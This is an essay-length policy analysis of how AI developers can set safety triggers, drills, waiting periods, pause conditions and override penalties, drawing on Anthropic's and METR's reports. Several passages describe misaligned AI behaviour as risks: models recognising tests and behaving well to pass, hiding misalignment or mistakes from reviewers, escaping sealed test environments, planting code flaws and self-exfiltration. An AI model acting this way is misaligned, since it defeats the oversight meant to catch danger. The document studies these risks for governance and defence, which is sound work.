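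The company could test more directly whether under 0.5 percent of attempts last 48 hours, but establishing that with 95 percent confidence would take about 600 drills without a failure. For the 24-hour limit, 59 drills without a failure give the same confidence. Even 59 is a lot, and the company would have to automate most of them. Twenty clean drills would be much weaker evidence, because a company that misses the limit 10 percent of the time would have a 12 percent chance of getting through all 20.

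The 48 hours will also change as models improve. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) pairs "key risk indicators", which track the danger, with "key control indicators", which track the safeguards. When a risk indicator reaches a set level, its control indicator must reach a matching one. Here, the risk indicator is how long attackers need with the model, and the control indicator is how long the company takes to stop them. If a new model lets attackers finish in 20 hours, the company's limit should fall to 10. Setting the limit at half the attackers' time would make this adjustment automatic, if the company repeats the rehearsal for each new model.

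The rule also has to specify who runs the drills and when. The company could hire an outside firm to run 59 drills each quarter, at times the firm chooses, and count a missing report as a failure. Otherwise the company could avoid a bad result by postponing the drills.

The firm also needs the right to publish what it finds. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers, who work at METR, kept all their conclusions. But they were reviewing a finished report, and a company would have more reason to use its veto if a bad review could stop a launch.

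Drills can miss failures that monitoring doesn't detect. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), which interprets the report for security specialists, highlights a gap in Anthropic's filters that lasted eleven months before the company disclosed it. Staff can't respond to an alert that never appears, so some drills should begin with someone secretly switching off a filter to see how long staff take to notice.

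### When a warning justifies delay

A drill measures response time directly, but most tests of a model give only an indirect sign of danger and are sometimes wrong. Suppose that 10 percent of models are dangerous, and that a test catches 80 percent of those but also wrongly flags 15 percent of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, the results would be:

| Result | Dangerous models | Safe models | Share that are dangerous |
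|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 135 | 37 percent |
| Passed | 20 | 765 | 2.5 percent |

A flagged model is about 15 times as likely to be dangerous as one that passed. Most flagged models are still safe, because safe models are nine times as common as dangerous ones to begin with, so someone who wants to launch a flagged model could truthfully say it's probably fine.

Whether to delay depends on the stakes as well. Let *p* be the chance that the model is dangerous, *H* the expected harm that a delay would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of the delay. Delay is worth its cost when:

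> *p* × *H* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* ÷ *H*

In the earlier example, the delay costs $500 million and the catastrophe costs $100 billion. If a dangerous model has a 5 percent chance of causing the catastrophe, and the safeguards added during the delay would halve this chance, delaying a dangerous model prevents $2.5 billion in expected harm. The delay is therefore worthwhile whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 20 percent. This is true of a flagged model, which has a 37 percent chance of being dangerous, but not of one that passed. Without the test, every model would have a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, and the company would release them all.

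The test affects the decision only if delaying a dangerous model would prevent harm worth between about 2.7 and 39 times the cost of the delay. Above that range, the company should delay even the models that pass. Below it, the company should release even the flagged ones.

The 10 percent is the hardest of these numbers to defend, because nobody has a long record of dangerous and safe frontier models. If only 1 percent of models were dangerous, a flagged model would have a 5 percent chance of being dangerous, and the same $500 million delay would no longer be worthwhile. A developer can get better evidence about the 80 percent by deliberately training some dangerous models and checking how many its testers catch.

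A developer can deal with the uncertainty by adopting a "cannot rule out" standard, which treats a threshold as crossed unless the evidence shows otherwise. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy, for example, required an affirmative case that its models were far enough from each threshold. This stricter standard catches more of the dangerous models, but it also holds back more of the safe ones, because the evidence about a safe model is often inconclusive too.

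Suppose this standard raises the share of dangerous models flagged from 80 to 95 percent, and the share of safe models flagged from 15 to 40 percent. Of the 100 dangerous models, 5 get through instead of 20, while false alarms rise from 135 to 360. The company therefore delays 240 more models to catch 15 more dangerous ones, or 16 extra delays for each one caught. At $500 million per delay, this is worthwhile only if delaying a dangerous model prevents at least $8 billion in expected harm, and in the example it prevents $2.5 billion. If the response were instead a brief restriction costing $100 million, the break-even point would fall to $1.6 billion and the stricter standard would pay off. The stricter standard makes most sense when the possible harm is enormous or the first response is cheap.

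Whichever standard a company chooses, it should also set the number of attempts in advance. A dangerous model with a 20 percent chance of passing one test has a 49 percent chance of passing at least one of three, if the errors are independent. If a team can retest without limit, the model will usually pass eventually.

### Anthropic's automated research threshold

Some dangers have no clear starting point. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is an attempt to define a trigger for one of them, the risk that AI systems will speed up AI research so much that other dangerous abilities arrive before anyone has prepared for them.

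Under its July 2026 policy, Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress has accelerated dramatically, probably because of automation. To meet the second condition, Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. Progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help, over at least three generations of models. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

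Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, the gain in one year would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold. If computing power still only tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress.

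Researchers would have to speed up by much more than that, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) of METR uses a simple economic model in which labour and computing power contribute equally to new algorithms. In this model, tripling the rate of algorithmic progress takes nine times as much labour, because the effect of labour grows only with its square root. She puts the necessary speed-up at roughly four to nine times, but thinks it may now be about ten, since researchers find the easy ideas first. A survey in which staff reported getting twice as much done would therefore fall far short of showing that the threshold had been met.

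Anthropic rewrote its whole policy in February 2026 and has revised this threshold twice since. It described the April revision as mostly clarification, with some substantive changes to match what it had meant. In July, it decided that it wouldn't count as meeting the threshold if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been, but the overall pace stayed constant or even slowed because something else was holding it back.

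Suppose a company's models would gain 5 points a year on some index without AI help, their fastest sustained gain without it was 10 points a year, and they now gain 12. AI has more than doubled the expected rate, but the threshold isn't met until the gain reaches 20. Anthropic's reasoning is sensible, since the threshold is meant to mark the start of self-reinforcing progress. The timing is less comfortable, because the revision took effect on 8 July, one week before the date on which Anthropic's next Risk Report would assess its models.

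Measuring the acceleration has been at least as hard as defining it. In its February report, Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from automated research as very low. Most of its tests of autonomous work had become too easy for its models, and the conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. In its May summary, METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample, the framing of its questions and Anthropic's decision to count a missing answer as a no. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. METR still accepted the conclusion because it had other evidence that the model couldn't do automated research.

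By August, Anthropic's answer was much closer to the twofold threshold. It reported that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, and it lowered its confidence because its best tests no longer registered improvements, according to a news item on the trading platform Webull. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less reassuring private version of the report, with a central estimate just under two that Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote in that version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

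METR read the private version and published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. It agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed what it called the "early warning threshold".

Their main reason was that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, so METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Even so, *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by then.

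METR also looked at how fast Anthropic was progressing by October, using data on unreleased models and interviews with staff. Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public evidence comes mainly from an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about as well.

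The estimate also depended on which models were included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that it had been about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document and rose to 1.9 when recent internal models were added. Anyone who followed only public releases could still have argued that there had been a single jump and no lasting change of pace.

The cause of the acceleration is also uncertain. When Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview, an unusually large advance, it attributed the gains it could identify to human research (quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*). METR judged that by October AI accounted for most of the increase, about 80 percent by its subjective estimate, but Anthropic's staff didn't agree on a figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted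 most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders can't settle the matter.

Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

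Much of this disagreement is about the standard of proof. Anthropic's policy requires only that the role of automation be "plausible", but it doesn't specify how sure the company must be that progress has doubled. If the threshold had applied whenever Anthropic couldn't rule out a doubling, the private report's wording would have triggered it in August. If it applied only when a doubling was more likely than not, most of the researchers would have said it hadn't been met. A rule with a numerical limit also needs a stated level of confidence, or people who agree on all the evidence can still reach opposite decisions.

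On 9 November, Anthropic published a document saying that it didn't consider its newest model, Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the research is heading.

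Including expectations in the trigger was a good decision, because by the time benchmark scores show that research has sped up, the faster research has already happened. Anthropic admitted to investors that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. But nobody outside the company can check an expectation. Zinner notes that Anthropic didn't state which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected, and its forecasts were among the material it kept METR from discussing publicly. A developer could reduce this problem by giving dated forecasts to an outside evaluator, which would publish them a year later alongside what happened.

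### How triggers fail

A company under pressure can move a threshold once it knows the result. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects that any leading developer whose model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless will change the threshold or otherwise ignore it. He also expects developers to act on obvious dangers that fall short of a threshold, and he thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions so far. But he would like them to honour a threshold even when they think a case shouldn't count, and to accept some real sacrifices to do so.

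A developer can have legitimate reasons to change a test. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying tests in advance because such tests could miss new risks or indicate danger too early, and because its most accurate tests kept changing. It also dropped a fixed sixfold safety buffer, judging that the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. The same revision downgraded the threshold for models that could copy themselves and adapt, so that reaching it would lead to further evaluation and faster preparation instead of automatically requiring stronger safeguards.

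These changes may all have been improvements, but together they left outsiders with much less to check. A company could remain free to improve a test and still be accountable by publishing each result under both the old limit and the new one for at least a year after any change.

A model may also behave well because it recognises that it's being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. Anthropic argues that it only partly undermines its assessments of whether its models are misaligned. Mowshowitz thinks the effect could be much larger, especially if a model is dangerously misaligned. That seems right, because such a model has the most to gain from hiding it.

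Suppose that, in the earlier test example, half of the dangerous models recognise the test and pass by behaving well. The test now catches 40 of the 100 dangerous models instead of 80, and the share of passing models that are dangerous rises from 2.5 to 7.3 percent. The company would see fewer warnings and might conclude that its models were getting safer.

Tests that closely resemble ordinary work make recognition harder. It also helps to measure something other than the model's good behaviour. In the 48-hour case, the company times its own response to an attack team, so the result doesn't depend on whether the model being misused suspects a drill. (If another AI model does the monitoring, though, that one might.)

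Even an honestly reported measurement can stop reflecting the harm it stands for. In the 48-hour case, staff under pressure to improve their times might close accounts at the first sign of trouble. The 95th percentile could fall to 10 hours while attackers opened new accounts and carried on. To catch this, the company would have to rehearse the whole attack about once a year and check that cutting off an account still stops it.

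Anthropic's measures of research ability have already diverged in this way. On the benchmark index, an internal system called Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, which Mowshowitz estimates is about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent and Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and didn't give it many general skills. Under a trigger based only on the index, Model 2 would have counted as a small step, although it was much better at the research work the threshold is about.

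Counting the code that AI writes would be a worse measure. In a discussion of Kwa's estimate of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers, one commenter described testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often. The index has a similar weakness, because it mostly covers tasks with clear instructions and gradable answers. According to AP's (2026) summary of METR's finding, Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but progress on open-ended research could be slower. The problem is likely to get worse. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

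Finally, no trigger covers a scenario that nobody wrote down. Anthropic's report assesses eight ways in which a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, such as planting flaws in code or copying itself out of the company, but not sloppy work or honest mistakes. Mowshowitz objects that the events leading up to the Hugging Face break-in mostly involved incidental harm, including accidental damage to OpenAI's training process. He also argues that defences against the eight listed dangers are poor evidence about unlisted ones, because the company designed those defences with the list in front of it.

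A company can roughly estimate how much its list is missing. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method, which he credited to Alan Turing, for estimating the chance that the next observation will be of a kind never seen before. The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of observations. If a company has recorded 40 incidents, and 10 of them were the only ones of their kind, there is about a 25 percent chance the next will be of a new kind. The method relies on future incidents resembling past ones, so the true figure is probably higher for a company that keeps introducing more capable models.

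Given these odds, the company should treat any serious incident that none of its written scenarios describes as a trigger, and count it as a failed test for the activity involved. For example, if an agent got out of a sealed test environment, the rule would apply even if the company hadn't imagined the route it took.

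## Fixing the consequence in advance

A company that defines a trigger but no consequence has agreed only on when to discuss what to do. Suppose it thinks a new model has a 10 percent chance of failing a test, and that a failure should lead to a delay costing $500 million. When the company writes the rule, the expected cost of committing to the delay is $50 million. Once the model has failed, keeping that commitment costs the full $500 million, and by then there is a launch date and customers are waiting. The company will be tempted to doubt the test, even though the evidence of danger is now stronger than when it made the commitment.

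Deciding early also has a drawback, because the company knows less about the remedies. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, found this drawback to be small in a related case. In Gan's economic model, a developer divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research on new capabilities. The developer loses little by committing to a safety share before anyone knows how well safety research works, unless that research also advances capabilities. However, Gan tested only rules that keep the shares constant, and a company can correct a budget more easily than a launch.

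### Five possible responses

The response should block the route to harm that the scenario describes. Adding safeguards disrupts the business least, and a company whose filters fail will have to repair them in any case. But repairs take time, and nobody knows whether they work until someone has attacked them. The rule therefore also needs a restriction that applies until the repairs have been made and tested.

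Limiting access can start within hours and is easy to undo. The company can also keep the limits narrow, for example by reserving some tools for customers whose identity it has checked. Limiting access is suited to preventing misuse by outsiders, but it doesn't address the company's own use of the model.

Delaying release protects against misuse by all customers, but not against theft or harm from internal use, as METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying release without also delaying development and internal use. Internal models are already well ahead of public ones. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton calculates that Anthropic's internal models were about 5 points ahead of its public ones on the benchmark index between late February and late September 2026. If 1.5 points is about a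 month of progress, as Mowshowitz estimated, that lead is more than three months.

Brinton would let companies use only publicly released models in their own research. Outsiders could easily understand this rule, but a company might then release a doubtful model early because its researchers wanted to use it.

Stopping internal use reduces the risk that a model might sabotage research, break into other systems or speed up the development of its successor. It is disruptive when staff rely on the model for much of their work. The rule has to exempt testing, or nobody could collect the evidence needed to resume use.

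Only a stop to training prevents a more dangerous set of weights from existing. Even so, it may not delay dangerous capabilities by much if research continues. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to its next training run will put them off by only two or three days, or slightly more. Researchers can keep improving their methods during the stop and apply the improvements when training restarts. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) points out that someone could also steal those methods, even if the company never trained the model.

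### One hard line or several steps

With a single severe penalty, a tiny difference in the result can be worth a lot of money. Suppose a company must cancel a launch if its 95th percentile response time is above 24 hours. A result of 24.1 hours would cost it $500 million more than a result of 23.9, although the danger is practically the same. With 59 drills, the 95th percentile is the third-longest attempt, so a manager who gets one slow drill thrown out on a technicality may save the launch. Managers can do this without lying, by examining the slow drills more critically than the fast ones.

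Graduated steps, like those in the bank payout table, make each dispute less valuable and are easier to apply early.

The weakness of graduated restrictions is that a company can get used to them. If the mildest restriction costs $1 million a month and fixing the problem costs $30 million, accepting the restriction is cheaper for the first two and a half years. The rule can prevent this by moving the company to the next stricter restriction whenever two tests in a row leave it at the same level.

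A hard limit is still better for steps that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a model's weights. It also suits cases where an agent has reached the internet from a sealed test environment, since slowing the agent down is not a sensible alternative to stopping it.

### The 48-hour case in three bands

In the invented case, criminals need 48 hours of undetected misuse to black out 100,000 homes, and the company's limit for stopping them is 24 hours at the 95th percentile. The attackers in the rehearsal relied on the model's network tools, which let it connect to other computers and act on them, so the company focuses its restrictions on those tools.

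| 95th percentile | Consequence | Retest | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 24, up to 36 hours | No new customers get network tools, and no stronger model launches with them | Within 60 days | In a set of 124 drills, no more than 2 last over 24 hours |
| Above 36, up to 48 hours | In addition, existing customers need an identity check to use the tools | Within 30 days | A result of 36 hours or less removes the identity check |
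| Above 48 hours | No customer may use the tools | Within 14 days | A result of 48 hours or less, and a written account of what caused the slowest drills and how staff fixed it |

The harshest band starts at 48 hours because, at that level, at least 1 attempt in 20 lasts long enough for the attack to succeed. Under the earlier assumptions, the yearly chance of a blackout is about 1 in 2,600 at 36 hours and 1 in 1,000 at 48 hours, both higher than the 1 in 10,000 the company accepts. Each consequence starts within a day of the outside firm's report, and a missed retest moves the company to the next harsher band.

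The first result is 60 hours, so the company switches off network tools for all customers the next day. Nobody has to decide whether the result is serious enough to act on. Staff then examine the slowest drills and find that weekend alerts were waiting for one senior manager, the only person allowed to close a business account, so they give the analysts on duty the same authority.

Two weeks later, the retest result is 30 hours. The yearly chance of a blackout has fallen from about 1 in 530 to 1 in 5,300, which is still almost twice what the company accepts. Existing customers get their tools back without an identity check, because the result is below 36 hours. New customers have to wait, and a stronger model can launch only without the tools.

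The next retest, within 60 days, gives 22 hours, which is under the limit, but 2 of the 59 drills lasted more than 24 hours. A company whose true 95th percentile was exactly 24 hours would have a 43 percent chance of doing at least this well. The last restriction stays while the outside firm runs another 65 drills to complete the set of 124. If all 65 end within 24 hours, the company lifts the restriction, because such a company would have less than a 5 percent chance of doing that well across the full set. The company tightens access on a single measured result but needs stronger evidence to restore it fully.

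### What could play the part of bank capital

A bank holds capital before it suffers a loss, the capital absorbs the loss, and the regulator can demand more capital after a bad stress test. An AI developer could hold several things in reserve, but none has all three of these features.

For misuse, spare monitoring capacity is similar to a bank's capital buffer. If staff handle 300 alerts on an ordinary day, a rule could require enough people to handle 450, and 600 after poor results in a drill. A wave of attacks would use up this reserve much as a recession uses up capital. But extra staff don't help against theft or an attack that sets off no alert.

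A developer could also have to raise its level of security. Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants auditors to use simulated cyberattacks to test how well companies protect their model weights. Failing a simulation could trigger the requirement, but the work might take months. Security also can't absorb part of a loss, because a thief who gets through once has a complete copy of the model. The number of repairs is a poor measure of security. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), but that number doesn't show how many remain.

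Companies can move staff more quickly. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. Headcount is easy to check, but it measures effort rather than results. A hundred engineers new to safety work may achieve little in their first months, and a company could meet a staffing quota by renaming teams.

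Computing power has the advantage that an auditor can express it as a ratio, like a bank's capital. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies disclose how they divide their computing power, that an independent auditor verify the figures, and that companies shift some computing power away from capabilities research. In the paper's example, capabilities research falls from 64 to 19 percent of the total. Other research and safeguard classifiers each rise from 4 to 11 percent, and most of the rest goes to customers.

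A rule could lower the share of computing permitted for capabilities research after a bad stress test. In Gan's model, taking computing from customers and spending it early on safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the danger is smaller to begin with. Those figures depend on assumptions about how much safety research achieves, which nobody can yet check. Unlike capital, a large research budget can't absorb any harm when a model gets out.

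Time is measured in the same unit whether the danger is theft, sabotage or misuse. A developer could keep slack in its schedule and be required to add more after a bad result. But unlike capital, which protects a bank without further action, an extra month helps only if someone uses it to find or fix problems. The delay also gives competitors an extra month.

The most literal counterpart would be money to compensate victims, which a developer could provide by buying insurance or placing funds with an outside trustee. But even $5 billion would cover only a twentieth of a $100 billion catastrophe, and it couldn't undo any deaths. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Amodei as arguing that obeying AI regulations shouldn't protect companies from liability and that liability alone can't ensure safety, and agrees with him on both points.

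Posted funds make more sense as a penalty for breaking the rule. If a company forfeits $1 billion for launching a model when its own rule requires a delay, breaking the rule costs more than the $500 million it would lose by waiting. The trustee doesn't have to wait for a catastrophe or work out who caused it.

### Waiting periods before a model helps build its successor

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. The aim is to prevent AI systems from building their successors, and those successors from building theirs, without human intervention or understanding.

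Anthropic is trying a shorter version. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that the model can still do safety and security work, and that Amodei calls such steps experiments, not permanent commitments. According to The Straits Times, Amodei said the company might lengthen the wait, and that even a limited delay keeps a new model from starting on the next generation immediately.

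Waiting periods have an advantage over the other responses because they don't depend on a bad result. Every sufficiently advanced model has to wait, so nobody gains by explaining away a test. A company can still argue about which models are advanced enough and when training ended.

Two analyses estimate how much delay the waits would cause. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, assumes that the waits start in January 2027 and apply to every improvement in a model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the delay in the arrival of superintelligence (ASI).

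| Wait | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

The total delay can exceed a single wait because the wait recurs with each new model. It is still modest because, as Gould and Bostock explain, researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Both analyses rely on the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their rough agreement is weak confirmation. Lifland also stresses the wide uncertainty.

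In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) makes a cruder calculation, multiplying 14 days by six generations of models to get a total delay of 84 days before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI. Häggström considers this hopelessly inadequate and thinks the company should stop altogether. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Neither delay comes close to that, so most of the value of either has to come from what the company does in the meantime.

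### What must happen during the wait

The obvious use of a 14-day wait is testing, but it contains only ten business days. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* notes that the EU Code of Practice considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. METR had access to OpenAI's GPT-5 for four weeks before its release and spent three of them on active evaluation. A 60-day wait would leave time for outsiders to test a model, for the company to fix the problems they found, and for a second test.

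Some of the work can start before training ends. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that developers save checkpoints, or copies of the model, throughout training and send an auditor a short digital fingerprint of each one's exact weights. The developer could then use each checkpoint only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90. Longer waits may become necessary because some problems appear only when many agents work together, or when a model works on long tasks or keeps memories.

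A company could avoid a wait by improving its model in ten small steps, none of them significant alone. annawang's proposal would prevent this by comparing each checkpoint with the last model that completed its wait, so that small steps add up. Training could continue during the wait, because banning it would encourage developers to submit fewer checkpoints.

Part of the time could be used to run OpenAI's method of replaying past conversations with a new model, with privacy protections, to estimate how often the model will misbehave in realistic use. OpenAI reports that the method revealed new kinds of misaligned behaviour before release and made it harder for models to tell that they were being tested. OpenAI has also applied it to agents that use tools, and says the method can help assess risks before internal use.

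The company must also be ready to extend the wait. Anthropic's commitment, as worded, ends after 14 days whatever the tests have found. If testers discover on day 12 that a model hides its mistakes from the people checking its code, the model could still start work on its successor two days later. A better rule would set 14 days as the minimum and keep the restriction until the testers had reported and the company had met stated conditions.

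Outsiders also need to know that the company is actually waiting. Lifland's *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026) argues that nearly every such restriction requires verified records of how a company uses its computing power, because the company could otherwise run the new model on machines that nobody monitors. Those records would also allow a wait to be combined with a cap on computing power for research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) favour combining the two if politically feasible, because the cap slows research immediately and the wait has more effect in the long term.

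### When a pause can end

Parekh reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve. That explains the pause but doesn't specify how much improvement is enough, so a 1 percent gain would fit the description as well as a tenfold one. A usable condition specifies a test, a pass mark and the person who decides whether the company has met it.

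The company should have to explain why it failed the test and pass the same test with new attacks. Without the explanation, a better result in the 48-hour case might only mean that fewer drills happened to fall on a weekend.

Broad arguments that a model is safe are harder to judge. Deutscher reports that Amodei and OpenAI's leaders want progress past certain capability thresholds to depend on adequate safeguards. Westover doubts that this can work yet, because nobody knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Because the standard is unclear and the pressure to continue is strong, Westover expects auditors to approve dangerous models or to treat some companies more favourably than others. Westover would rather restrict research now, for example by barring models less than six months old from AI research.

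This objection is strong against a general finding that a model is safe, but much weaker against a narrow condition such as a detection time. A developer should therefore state the condition for resuming as a set of measurements wherever it can. If part of the condition still requires judgement, such as whether a model is hiding its abilities, the rule should require a minimum wait even when the argument for resuming looks convincing.

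The person who certifies the result shouldn't have a stake in the launch. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. These auditors could certify that a company has met its conditions, but an auditor has reason to be lenient with a client who can replace it. A fixed term and a fee that doesn't depend on the finding would help. Under Amodei's proposal, the outside examiner would be a federal agency or a government-licensed organisation, so a company would have less freedom to choose a lenient one.

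The rule should keep a pause in force until the certifier signs, even if a report is late or the evidence is inconclusive. Otherwise, a company could end the pause by waiting until attention moves elsewhere or a busy auditor runs out of time.

The same provision could make a pause last for years without a reason. Westover counts this among the risks of pausing based on safety arguments, since an adversary might build powerful AI first and the public would wait longer for the benefits. The certifier should therefore have a deadline, perhaps 30 days, as the Federal Reserve normally does when a bank disputes its buffer. If the certifier refuses, it should state which condition the company hasn't met and what evidence would meet it. If it misses the deadline, the case should pass to a second certifier, with the restriction still in force.

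## Limiting overrides and keeping the rule under competition

Any rule that can stop a launch needs an override, because nobody can foresee every case in which a pause would do more harm than good. But a company is most tempted to use the override when a competitor is catching up, and if it does so every time, the rule will soon stop constraining its decisions.

### A promise that becomes more expensive

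Before the results of a safety test are known, promising to delay any model that fails has a low expected cost. In the earlier example, a 10 percent chance of a $500 million delay had an expected cost of $50 million. If the promise brings the company customers and staff worth $200 million, it is easy to make.

The model then fails, and if the company launches it anyway, there is a 3 percent chance of a $100 billion catastrophe within a year. The company would bear only $5 billion of the damage, so its own expected loss is $150 million. It would also lose $400 million from lost public trust. A delay still costs $500 million if the nearest rival is a year behind, but $2 billion if the rival is only a month behind and can take the company's customers.

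| Cost to the company | Rival a year behind | Rival a month behind |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the promise and delay | $500 million | $2 billion |
| Break the promise and launch | $550 million | $550 million |

The company is $50 million better off keeping its promise to delay if its rival is distant, but if the rival is close, delaying costs it almost four times as much as launching. Launching also exposes everyone else to an expected loss of $2.85 billion, so the delay is still worthwhile overall, but the company makes the decision and doesn't bear that loss.

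The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described a similar problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A government that wants to keep houses off a flood plain can announce that it won't build dams there. Once the houses exist, though, building dams makes sense, so people who foresee this build there anyway. The government's plan is time-inconsistent, meaning that the best policy to announce isn't the best one to carry out later, even though the government means well and nothing unexpected has happened.

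Similarly, anyone who can work out the table will doubt the company's promise as soon as a close race looks likely, and the promise will then attract much less than $200 million. Kydland and Prescott suggested making rules slow to change, for example by having Congress pass economic policy rules that take effect only after two years.

### What an override should cost

A rule with no exceptions could be dangerous too, for instance if a flawed model were the best available defence against an attack already under way. In *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992), the political economist Susanne Lohmann analysed how much freedom to leave for overriding a commitment. In her model, a government hands monetary policy to a central banker who is stricter about inflation than the government is, but the government can overrule the banker if it accepts a penalty. The best penalty is above zero but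 finite. In ordinary times, overruling the banker isn't worth the penalty, so the strict policy stands. In a severe crisis it would be worth it, so the banker gives way just enough to avoid being overruled.

Overriding the rule costs the AI company $400 million in lost trust, which is too little to deter it. Adding the earlier $1 billion forfeit, held by an outside trustee, would raise the cost of launching to $1.55 billion, still less than the $2 billion cost of a delay. A forfeit of $2.45 billion would raise the cost of launching to $3 billion, which equals the expected damage to the whole world. The company would then override the rule only if a delay cost it more than $3 billion.

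Few companies will lock up that much money, so the override procedure also has to provide some restraint. A named body should decide on overrides, and its members' pay shouldn't depend on the launch. The body should publish its reasons, because a secret override would cost the company just $150 million, without the $400 million in trust it would lose if people found out.

The override also needs an expiry date, because a close race may end after a few months and an override with no end date effectively repeals the rule. If the override lapses after 30 days, the company has to justify it and pay again to renew it.

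Canadian law has most of these features. If the finance minister and the Bank of Canada can't agree on monetary policy, the minister can overrule the bank with a written directive. The directive needs cabinet approval, must be specific and must apply for a stated period. The government must publish it at once. By the mid-2020s, no minister had issued one.

### How Anthropic dropped its pause commitment

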